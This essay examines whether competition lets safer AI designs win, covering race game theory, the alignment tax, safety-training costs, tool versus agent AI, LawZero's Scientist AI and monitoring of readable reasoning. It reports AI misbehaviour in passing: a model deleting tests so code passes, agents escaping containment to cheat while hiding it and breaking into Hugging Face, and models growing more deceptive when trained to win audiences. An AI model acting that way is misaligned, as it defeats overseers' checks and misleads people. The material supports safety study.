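# Will the safest known AI designs be the ones that get built? Competition, cost and the choice of design

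## Two claims about which AI systems get built

AI safety researchers have proposed ways of building advanced AI that they expect to be less dangerous than the usual methods. But companies and governments decide what to build, and they are competing for customers, investors, staff and national advantage. A safer method that costs more or takes longer may lose out, even if it works well. How likely that is, and what could prevent it, are questions for economics and game theory as well as technical research.

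An AI model is a program that learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. For example, a model told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. That does little harm, but the worry is that a similar mismatch in a far more capable system could cost lives or put the system beyond anyone's control. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations it never met in training.

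A safer design is a proposed way of building or training AI that should carry less risk than the usual way at similar capability. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, described two early ones:

- Friendly AI: a system with benevolent motivations that stay stable while it rewrites its own code.
- Stable brain emulation: a software copy of the brain of a particular person whose motivations are already known.

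According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), the frontier in December 2026 is largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia follow them in the United States. China's field is larger, with Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and many smaller firms all maintaining their own models. The food-delivery company Meituan entered in June 2026 with a model that it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Despite talk of slowing down at the frontier, no formal agreement to do so existed as of August 2026 (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*).

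The gap between these developers depends on the measure. The website Arena ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. In its ranking for 16–22 November, reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google held the top three places, Meta was fourth and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd but was only 39 points behind the leader, which means users would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. These votes measure taste more than ability. On hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones. By either measure, a developer that pauses for a year risks being overtaken.

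### Order and persistence

One claim, about order, is that whoever first reaches a new level of capability may use a riskier design than the safest one known. The other, about persistence, is that developers may keep building risky systems after a safe one exists. People often treat the two as one problem, "the race problem", but either claim can be true without the other, as an invented case shows.

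Two companies, Alder and Birch, want to build an AI that can do the work of a whole research department. Alder uses the standard method, which takes 18 months. Birch uses a safer design, which takes 24. If they start on the same day, Alder finishes first, and for six months the most capable system in the world is a risky one. Birch then releases a system that does the same work at the same price, and customers who have seen Alder's system misbehave switch to it. Alder drops its own method and licenses Birch's. In this example, the claim about order is true, but the claim about persistence is false.

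Suppose instead that Birch starts a year earlier, and so finishes six months ahead of Alder, but its system costs twice as much to run. Alder carries on, launches at half the price and takes most of the market. The risky system gets built even though the safe one came first. Even if Birch's system behaves perfectly for years, that doesn't make Alder's any safer.

The two stories also call for different remedies. In the first, a research advance that cut eight months from Birch's schedule would put Birch first, since 16 months is less than 18. In the second, the same advance would achieve almost nothing, because Birch already leads and the problem is the running cost.

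Under either of two extreme assumptions, only the claim about order matters. In a 2019 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*, the person asking the question compared safety research to engineering a much safer car, which is wasted effort if few people buy the car. One reply was that the comparison fails for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do every kind of intellectual work, because whoever has a safe and sufficiently powerful AGI has won and could control rival projects or buy them up. If that is right, persistence is no problem. Persistence also doesn't matter if the first risky system causes a disaster from which nobody recovers. Both assumptions require a single system to become overwhelmingly powerful before its rivals catch up, which is hard to reconcile with developers being a few months apart,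 unless capability jumps very suddenly.

### A design nobody knows how to build, and a design nobody chooses

The word "known" matters in the claim about order because safe AI might be missing for either of two reasons. Perhaps nobody has worked out how to make it, or perhaps every developer has passed over a published method. These situations look alike from outside, but they need different remedies. If the method is unknown, finding it takes research, which no law or contract can replace. Getting developers to use a known method requires changing their incentives, and more research helps only if it makes the safer design cheaper or quicker.

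Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that the world is in the first situation. On the website of their 2025 book about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), the page *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* describes AI researchers as "flying blind", with almost no chance of success. They therefore think it does not matter who wins the race or how careful the winner intends to be. If they are right, the claim about order matters much less, because some known designs may be safer than others but even the safest is not safe enough. The claim matters in practice only to the extent that some available design would substantially reduce the danger.

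Many proposals fall between the two situations. A method may work on small models without anyone knowing whether it would work on a frontier model or what it would cost there. A developer that declines to use it can truthfully call it unproven, and it will stay unproven until some developer pays to test it on a frontier model.

### Why a known design might go unused

A developer can pass over a safer design without being reckless or ignorant. One reason is what economists call an externality, a cost of an action that falls on people other than the one who takes it. Suppose that Alder could delay a release by three months for more testing, at a cost of $200 million. The tests would cut the chance of an accident doing $50 billion of damage from 3% to 1%, which is worth $1 billion on average. But Alder would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, so the tests are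 worth only $100 million to it. It skips them, and the world is $800 million worse off on balance. If the law made Alder pay for more than a fifth of the damage, the tests would be worth more to it than they cost.

Alder still buys some safety in this example; it would pay for any equally effective precaution that cost less than $100 million. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), makes the same point about a race for the whole world. A winner has no use for a ruined world, so we should expect less safety than people would want, but not necessarily none. The notes compare the situation to a tragedy of the commons, in which each party gains by neglecting safety and does a small harm to everyone. Miles Brundage, whose comments the notes include, doubted that safety and capability conflict as much as they do in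 Bostrom's simple model. Customers might reward careful companies, and an AI that works closely with people might have to be safe to be useful. To the extent that this happens, the company that pays for safety gets the benefit.

The other reason is what rivals do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. It can be stable and still be bad for everyone. Suppose Alder and Birch each choose between the safer and the riskier design and score the outcome in points. The table shows Alder's points under two assumptions about what a company gains by being the only one to choose the riskier design. Birch's points mirror Alder's.

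| Alder builds | Birch builds | Alder's points if cutting corners alone pays | Alder's points if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| safer | safer | 3 | 3 |
| riskier | safer | 4 | 2 |
| safer | riskier | 0 | 0 |
| riskier | riskier | 1 | 1 |

If a company gains by being the only one to cut corners, Alder does better with the riskier design whatever Birch does. Alder gets 4 points instead of 3 if Birch is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if Birch is not. The same is true for Birch, so both build the riskier design and get 1 point each, though both could have had 3 by being careful. This outcome is the only equilibrium of the game, which is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful does not help by itself, because each company gains by breaking it.

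If the 4 is replaced with a 2, Alder prefers the safer design when Birch builds it too, and the riskier one when Birch builds that. There are then two equilibria, one in which both companies are careful and one in which neither is, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their account, racing raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy, so a state that wants to survive has less to gain from racing than it may think. In a trust dilemma, a promise to be careful could hold, provided that each side can check on the other. Whether the companies face one depends largely on a single number in the table, which no one can look up. Real races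 also have more than two entrants and more than two levels of caution, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, worked out the Nash equilibrium for one such race.

### Where the worry came from

Early writing was more about the danger of the machines than about competition between their builders. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the features that a benevolent AI would need, and *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) counted machine intelligence among the technologies that bring both unprecedented risks and unprecedented opportunities. By 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues were warning of an arms race that might go to the competitor "most willing to trade off safety measures for speed", crediting the idea to a 2009 paper by Carl Shulman. They also thought that the competitive advantages of AI would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce.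 They expected the first self-improving AI to shape everything after it, so they cared most about which AI came first. Bostrom gave the worry its best-known form in *Superintelligence*. He argued that if several projects are close and the first to finish gains a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. In 2017 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano moved the emphasis from who wins to how much capability and efficiency safety takes away. He asked for alignment methods that are competitive, meaning that the resulting system is about as capable and efficient as the best that anyone could build by any means. His reason, quoted in *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*, was that "you can't unilaterally use uncompetitive alignment techniques"; without global coordination, the most efficient systems would come from whoever accepted the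 most risk. That made the size of this loss, which researchers now call the alignment tax, a central question for anyone proposing a safer design.

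## What a safer design costs its builder

The alignment tax includes lost capability and efficiency, as well as any extra money, computing power and developers' time that the aligned system needs, according to *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong. The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system works as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to build the unaligned one. At the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the performance, so people must choose between an unaligned system and none. The real tax is probably somewhere in between, so it matters how it compares with what developers would accept.

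Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, distinguished two responses to the alignment tax. In the first, companies and governments accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. The second is to lower the tax, either by advancing algorithms that are easy to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. The first response requires every developer to accept the cost each time it builds a new model, while a lower tax helps even with developers who care little about safety.

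In a later debate with a more pessimistic researcher, Christiano guessed that alignment would get 5% to 50% of total investment, depending on how serious the risk looked. If the risk looked significant but subtle, he expected concern about it to delay systems by three to six months. The other researcher expected 1% to 5% of investment, and doubted that money and time would produce progress on alignment.

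### Turning the tax into months

A safer design can cost more to build, or be worth less once built. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, treated these as separate tests. A method passes the first, training competitiveness, if a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses a broader term, implementation competitiveness, for much the same thing. A method passes the second, performance competitiveness, if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger wanted proposals to pass both tests as well as be safe, because a proposal to build nothing would be perfectly safe but wouldn't change what others build.

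In the invented cases of Alder and Birch, the design that took 24 months instead of 18 had a training problem, and the one that cost twice as much to run had a performance problem. Slow training matters mainly for the claim about order, and a weak or expensive product matters mainly for the claim about persistence.

Whether a method passes Hubinger's test of training depends on who is using it. A developer a year ahead of its rivals can survive a delay that would ruin one a month ahead. The result also depends on the alternatives. Learning by trial and error in realistic simulated worlds could cost far more than learning from text, but the extra cost would not matter if text alone could never produce a powerful system.

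To add up a delay and a loss of capability, one can convert both into months. Suppose that Alder is seven months ahead of Birch, and that the best systems gain one point a month on some overall test of ability. A safer design would take Alder two months longer to train, and the result would score three points lower. Birch needs three months to gain three points, so the design costs Alder five months of lead and leaves it with two. In general,

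lead left = lead now − delay − (points lost ÷ points gained per month)

With a lead of only four months, Alder would come out a month behind Birch.

Faster progress makes matters worse for Alder. If both companies gain two points a month, Alder's seven-point advantage is a lead of only three and a half months. Losing three points sets Alder back a month and a half, and the delay still takes two months, so the whole lead is gone. Delays can also add up. Suppose progress is one point a month again, and each model with the safer design scores three points lower and takes two extra months. Alder loses the three points only once, but it loses two months with every new model, so the second model uses up the two months it had left.

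### The unaligned benchmark and two gaps

Alder's three-point loss has to be measured against a baseline. Buck Shlegeris's *The theory-practice gap* (2021) draws the comparison as a bar chart of capability. The first bar shows the unaligned benchmark, the system one would get by training on whatever makes it most capable overall. Its builders have no idea how it thinks and can point it at only some goals.

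The second column shows the most that the alignment strategies of the time could achieve in theory. Its lower part is what Shlegeris called amplified humans, people working with the help of AI systems. Many strategies try to keep a model's behaviour within what these people can understand, for instance by training it to imitate them. This limits the model, because the benchmark system may use plans or reasoning that even they cannot follow. The upper part is what Shlegeris called empirical generalization, the possibility that a model that behaves well where people can check it also behaves well where they can't. No theory guarantees this, but it might turn out to be true of neural networks. Shlegeris thought that even with this part included, the column probably fell short of the benchmark.

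The third column is what developers would achieve in practice. It is lower than the second, and the difference is the theory-practice gap. Part of this gap comes from tedious work, such as checking the quality of the human judgements used in training. Other obstacles are harder. The best way of making a powerful system might resemble simulated evolution, which would leave no place for a trusted human judge. Some questions may also be too hard to compute, such as whether any input would make the system misbehave.

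Shlegeris put no numbers on the columns, but suppose their heights are 100, 70 and 50. Perfect engineering would raise the third column from 50 to 70. Gaining the other 30 points would require a better strategy, and until someone found one, a developer would have to give up that much capability or use the unaligned method. Some machine-learning researchers think the gap between the first two columns is so small that practical work is nearly all that matters, while pessimists think it is so large that practical work hardly matters. Shlegeris gave about a 30% chance that, before AGI, someone would find a scheme that looks really good and clearly solves most of the problems with existing schemes.

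Several readers objected that Shlegeris had put some obstacles in the wrong gap. Better engineering won't help if the most capable kind of AI has no place for a human judge, or if overseers can't answer a question because it is too hard to compute, so these obstacles lower the theoretical ceiling. Shlegeris had grouped them with the practical problems to make the point that the strategies might fall short even if none of these obstacles arose. That is a fair reason, but his grouping makes the third column a poor guide to what engineers could fix. Sorting the obstacles as the objectors suggested would lower the second column and leave more of the work to theorists.

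Others questioned the benchmark. One reader pointed out that an aligned system has to stop when people tell it to, so it will always do worse than one that carries on if the test measures only task completion. Part of the gap therefore comes from the safety requirement itself. Another reader thought that an aligned system need not match the benchmark if it is much better than people at alignment research, because it could solve the rest of the alignment problem itself. The reply was that it might be competing with an unaligned system doing capabilities research, which is probably easier because progress is simple to measure.

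### Pressure against inconvenience

A technique can pass both of Hubinger's tests and still go unused because it is inconvenient. Shlegeris's simple rule is that developers build aligned models if the pressure on them to use good enough techniques exceeds the inconvenience of using them. Pressure can come from a company's leaders and staff, among others. As an example of inconvenience, he imagined a technique that required writing all the training code in Haskell, a programming language that makes some kinds of mistake less likely. Machine learning is possible in Haskell, but the existing tools are in Python, and a company would be extremely reluctant to switch. A technique might also have many moving parts, or depend on skills the company lacks. For example, researchers who are good at running huge training jobs often dislike managing the people who label data, and may underuse methods that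 need them.

If a company ignores a good existing technique, the rule is a reason to ask how inconvenient it was. The technique may have been easy and the company just didn't care, in which case a little more pressure would be enough. Shlegeris would be surprised if that were the reason, since he thinks a serious effort could persuade basically all existing companies to take fairly easy steps. He thinks it more likely that the company cares somewhat but finds the technique too awkward. Research can then help without changing anyone's motives, by turning a fiddly procedure into a tool that works with the company's existing code. He sees this as much of the point of applied alignment research.

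If a safer technique is not competitive, even strong pressure on one company to use it may fail, because the company would lose ground to rivals under less pressure. Either someone has to make the technique more competitive, or the pressure has to be strong enough to make the whole world use it. A company that doesn't care about safety can always say that a technique is uncompetitive, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether that is true. Measuring how much the technique would set a company back makes the claim easier to check.

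### Safety training and lost ability

Most measurements cover only one part of the tax, the ability that a model loses in safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) calculates the tax as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so the tax is negative if the training improves the model. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts an improvement as a tax of zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. This definition assumes that the training always causes a loss, which researchers ought to test by experiment.

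*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the largest losses. The researchers took three open models that reason at length before answering and trained each on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. In one set of examples, SafeChain, the responses included a long chain of reasoning, while in the other, DirectRefusal, they consisted of a short fixed thought and a refusal. The researchers then tested the models on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and on 1,000 new harmful prompts. All figures in the table are percentages.

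| Model | Correct, no safety training | Correct, SafeChain | Correct, DirectRefusal | Harmful, no safety training | Harmful, SafeChain | Harmful, DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 51.5 | 35.4 | 60.4 | 30.8 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 50.7 | 42.1 | 6.3 |
| LIMO32B | 49.5 | 41.4 | 34.9 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 1.2 |

Safety training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but severely weakened reasoning. Ten minutes of it on eight chips lowered s1.1-32B's average score on GPQA and two mathematics tests from 63.4% to 32.5%. The model it was built from had scored 40.8%, so the safety training more than erased the gain from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's average by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the prompts. LIMO32B had the worst trade-off, losing eight points on GPQA with SafeChain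 and becoming no safer.

These figures reflect a crude method more than the smallest loss of reasoning ability that safety requires. After the reasoning training had finished, Huang and colleagues trained on safety examples alone, with nothing to preserve what the model had learned. Researchers have since tried to reduce the damage. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the safety training changes the others. According to the 2025 survey, earlier attempts of this kind reduced the safety tax, but a slight loss remained.

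An average loss can also include much larger losses on some tasks. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) repeated the same training eight times and tested the models on separate tasks. Scores for extracting information from text fell by 0.55 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Scores for producing output in JSON, a standard data format, fell by 3.52 points, and scores on a routing task fell by 30.16. Routing had the largest loss in all eight runs. A company that sells a routing product would find that loss prohibitive, while its competitors would hardly notice the technique's effects.

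Changing the data earlier in training seems to cost much less. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's data consisted of invented documents in which AIs face high-stakes choices and behave well. The researchers then gave the models thousands of situations, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The ordinary model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time and the altered one 9%. On questions for which the team had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

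After both models had gone through the usual later training, the altered model averaged 45% on seven tests of ability, against 49% for the ordinary one, and scored 11 points lower on two of them. Adding the documents only near the end of training raised the average to 47% and kept most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to a model it already has. Tice and colleagues could afford only one run of each model, so they cannot say how much of a two-to-four-point difference is luck. Their models are also far behind the frontier, and were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

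### Running costs and withheld abilities

Some safeguards don't change the model but make it more expensive to run. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block attempts to get help with things like chemical weapons. They guard against misuse more than misalignment, but they show how quickly engineering can reduce the added expense of a safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 38 in every 10,000 ordinary conversations.

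A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that needs much less compute. The team first built a stronger classifier that reads each answer together with the question, which used about 50% more compute than the old system. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, so that the stronger one had to check only about a tenth of conversations. Finally, they added probes, which are very small classifiers that reuse calculations the model has already made while writing its answer. The finished system uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the stronger classifier on its own, and it flags 5 in every 10,000 conversations. Multiplying the compute figures together puts the overhead at around 1%, but this is a rough estimate because the classifiers guarded different models. A competitor could hardly undercut Anthropic's prices by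 leaving out a safeguard that adds so little compute.

Open-weight developers cannot rely on such classifiers, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. Moonshot instead removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Maier (2026) explained in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody had set out to teach the model to hack. The skill came from security content in the general training data and security tasks in the later training, so Moonshot cut both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code the model supplied.

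A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model on 81%. Kimi K3 had succeeded on 33.3%, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), so the cuts undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot intended to reduce this skill, but doing so also made the model less useful to defenders who would use it to find holes in their own systems. The cuts also dropped Moonshot's model below DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%.

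The cuts do not seem to have done much harm to the model's other abilities. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Measuring the loss directly would require the coding score of the version without the cuts, but the published comparison covers only hacking. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, had the same worry about its model GLM-5.3 and delayed the release of the weights instead.

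### What competition rewards

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examined what a model learns when its builder trains it only to win. The study used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news. An audience of 20 simulated people, all played by another AI model, chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the messages that won. In the version of the experiment shown here, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful, then used another AI model to check the messages for faults.

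| Task and model | Wins against its untrained self | Fault | Messages with the fault, before | Messages with the fault, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
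| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Winning usually came with more deception, though most of the messages stayed honest. The gains were measured with a simulated audience, but people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou's summary makes the trade-off look clearer than it was, because it combines results from different models: a 4.9% gain in votes for Llama and a 22.3% rise in disinformation for Qwen.

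Two rows of the table don't fit the idea that models trade honesty for success. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but hardly sold any better, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. So the experiment shows that training to win can make a model dishonest by accident, but not how many sales an honest company would lose. Measuring that would require training a second model to sell, with a penalty for false claims, and comparing the two. If the honest model sold nearly as well, the alignment tax would be small, and the deception would mostly be the result of carelessness.

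### When safety pays for itself

Sometimes the tax is negative. An alignment windfall is an investment that a company expects to help with alignment and also to raise its profits within the next 3 to 12 months. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Collecting the ratings is expensive, but it makes the product far better. No company would want to sell the public a model like the early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that was trained only to be helpful. Nathan Labenz, who tested it, called it "totally amoral", and it once suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow down AI progress.

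A windfall can also come from choosing the right customers. Elicit makes an AI research assistant for people whose reputations depend on its answers. It breaks each research task into small steps that users can inspect. This makes the system easier to supervise, and it is also what the customers pay for. But companies can only benefit from windfalls they know about. Start-ups may miss some because they tend to plan only a month or two ahead, and a company that finds a profitable safety technique has a reason to keep it secret from its rivals.

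Safety is profitable only when someone will pay for it. Customers notice rude or false answers within days, but they don't notice a fault that would show up only in circumstances nobody has tested, which is the kind that worries alignment researchers most. Once every developer has adopted a profitable technique, it becomes standard. Training with human feedback already has, so a safer design now has to compete with models that use it.

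## Safer designs and what was built instead

Frontier models begin as predictors of text. Developers then train them on human ratings and by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. They increasingly sell the result as an agent, which acts on its own, for example by editing files or sending messages. Researchers have proposed safer alternatives. An AI could answer questions without acting, reason in words that people can read, or come with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Only readable reasoning is in wide use, and developers adopted it because it made their models more capable.

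### Tools that became agents

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tool AI from agent AI in a 2012 critique of Yudkowsky's institute. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions, in which both kinds of AI calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then takes that action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its probable results and other actions that would score well. If someone asked for a way to prevent human suffering, either kind might come up with two plans, killing everyone and curing every disease, but a person reading the tool's report would reject the first.

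Karnofsky thought a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", as *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* recounts. Yudkowsky replied that a tool AI would be far from trivial to build, and that it wasn't obvious AGI should or would take that form.

The best-known argument against tool AIs is in the essayist Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of the argument is economic, because a tool has to wait for a person to approve each action, which slows the work and adds labor costs. Suppose an AI can try out a fix to a program in six seconds, and its user needs a minute to read and approve each one. An agent gets through 600 fixes an hour, while a tool gets through about 55. Companies that require human approval will lose to companies that don't, at least where speed matters and mistakes do little damage.

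The other part of the argument is about learning, and it would hold even if people could approve actions instantly. A tool learns from whatever data its builders supply, while an agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a hard case. An AI that can run a program and see where it crashes will learn more about programming than one that only reads code. In Gwern's view "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems", so a ban on choosing actions makes an AI less intelligent as well as less useful.

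*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. When a user asks a tool for the best plan within their means, the AI itself may be the most powerful resource they have, so the best plan is likely to put the AI in charge of carrying it out. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers have the choice. On their book's website, *Aren’t AIs just tools?* says that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective, and that companies are deliberately making them agentic because users want it.

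Defenders of tools have a good reply to the argument about learning. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from predicting a fixed body of text, which has been a very efficient way to turn computing power into ability. On this view, tools and agents are specialised parts of one system, in which a large predictor provides most of the ability and a thin layer of software around it carries out the actions. Such an agent should also be easier to align than one that learned everything by pursuing goals. But the reply was stronger in 2023, when reinforcement learning was a small final step in training, than it is now that developers rely on it heavily. A predictor trained on human writing also picks up plans and goals from the people who wrote the text. In June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI giving outsiders access to GPT-3, someone connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by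 itself.

None of these replies addresses the economic argument, which events have supported. The first popular chatbots were close to Karnofsky's tools, since they could answer questions but do little else. Developers then gave them web browsers, files and the ability to run code. The safer form came first, so the claim about order was wrong in this case. But the claim about persistence was right, because having the safer form did not stop companies from building the riskier one.

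The added risk has already led to real incidents. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents in recent incidents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks while trying to avoid detection. An AI that could only answer questions might have suggested such a break-in, but a person would have had to carry it out.

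### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to remove an AI's goals as well as its ability to act. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build a system called Scientist AI. LawZero holds that agency requires intelligence, goals and a means of acting, and it hopes to make Scientist AI highly intelligent while minimising the other two.

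*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design's three stages in detail. The first stage prepares the data. If a website says that a medicine cures headaches, the system records that this website made this claim on this date. It reserves plain statements of fact for things like measurements, proofs and the results of computations, and for hypotheses whose truth it has yet to judge. A diary entry by someone desperate to stay alive therefore becomes evidence about that person, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue the diary and may acquire the same desperation.

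Next, a neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely any statement is to be true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities a perfect reasoner would reach by starting from fixed initial beliefs and updating them on all the data. The Predictor can answer directly or average over several possible explanations. Whenever the data show that somebody made a claim, one explanation it must consider is that the claim is true. This gives it practice judging truth on subjects where the data contain only opinions.

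The last stage decides what to do with a prediction. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chance of serious harm as 1 in 100 with the patch and 1 in 1,000 without it, so installing it would multiply the odds of harm by about ten. If the designers had set the limit at doubling the odds, the system would block the patch. The same check applies to the Predictor's own answers, since an answer can also cause harm.

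The most unusual feature is what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant training, in which nothing rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. Training on human ratings, by contrast, rewards a model for its answer's effect on the rater, and flattery can earn a higher rating than the truth. LawZero's rule even forbids choosing between two versions of the Predictor by comparing how well they do in use. Later events may enter the training data for a future Predictor, but only as ordinary records.

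The argument for safety starts from the kind of harm that no single mistake could cause. To bring it about, a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger of many different actions in a coordinated way. Very few of all possible Predictors would do that, and training gives no signal that leads towards them. The central theorem puts this as a bound:

chance of getting a dangerous Predictor ≤ R × C

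Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those that fit the data equally well, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could accidentally multiply that share. If one Predictor in a million were dangerous and training could raise the share at most a hundredfold, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most 1 in 10,000.

The theorem shows what has to be true for the system to be safe, but it doesn't measure R or C. Bengio and colleagues give plausible reasons for expecting both to be small, but nobody knows their values for a real network. They also list several dangers the theorem doesn't cover: honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, people misusing an honest Predictor, several Predictors interacting, and agents built around one. Much of the argument depends on the data-preparation stage, which is so far a list of requirements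 without a finished algorithm.

The standard way of building AI already worked when LawZero began, while Scientist AI needs new data, new training methods and probably years of testing. This largely explains why no developer built Scientist AI first. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027. The chipmaker Nvidia has donated computing power to support the work, and Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million in September 2026 (LawZero 2026).

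LawZero has also found a way around the economic argument against tools. Scientist AI will first be used to monitor agents such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini and block actions that look too dangerous. It then doesn't need to outsell the agents, as long as customers will pay for it as a guard. The classifiers that Anthropic uses to block requests for weapons show that a guard can add very little to running costs. But judging whether a long, technical piece of work will cause harm is much harder than recognizing a question about nerve gas, and a Predictor far less capable than the agent may not understand the work well enough to judge it. Using Scientist AI as a guard also leaves the risky design in place and makes it safer only where somebody installs the guard.

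### Reasoning that people can read

Before a reasoning model answers, it writes out its working, usually in ordinary language, in what researchers call a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and many colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, argues that chains of thought offer an unusual chance to oversee AI, and that developers could easily lose that chance.

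A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it produces. If a problem takes more steps than that allows, the model has to write down its intermediate results and read them back. A person or another AI can read the same text and stop an agent that is planning something harmful. Easy tasks don't require written working, so the text reveals most about hard ones. A harmful scheme that takes long planning would probably be a hard task.

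Developers trained models to reason in text because it improved the models' answers. People can read that text, so developers gained this safeguard with almost no extra effort. It is unclear whether they will keep it when another method works better.

One alternative is to let the model reason in vectors, the long lists of numbers it uses internally. Turning each step into a word throws away most of what those numbers contain. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta had a small model feed its internal state straight back into itself. It got 97% right on logic puzzles that required planning, against 77.5% for the same model reasoning in words, and used less than a third as many steps. It did worse on school mathematics, getting 34% right against 43%. If a later method beat text on everything, keeping reasoning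 readable would carry an alignment tax that it doesn't carry now.

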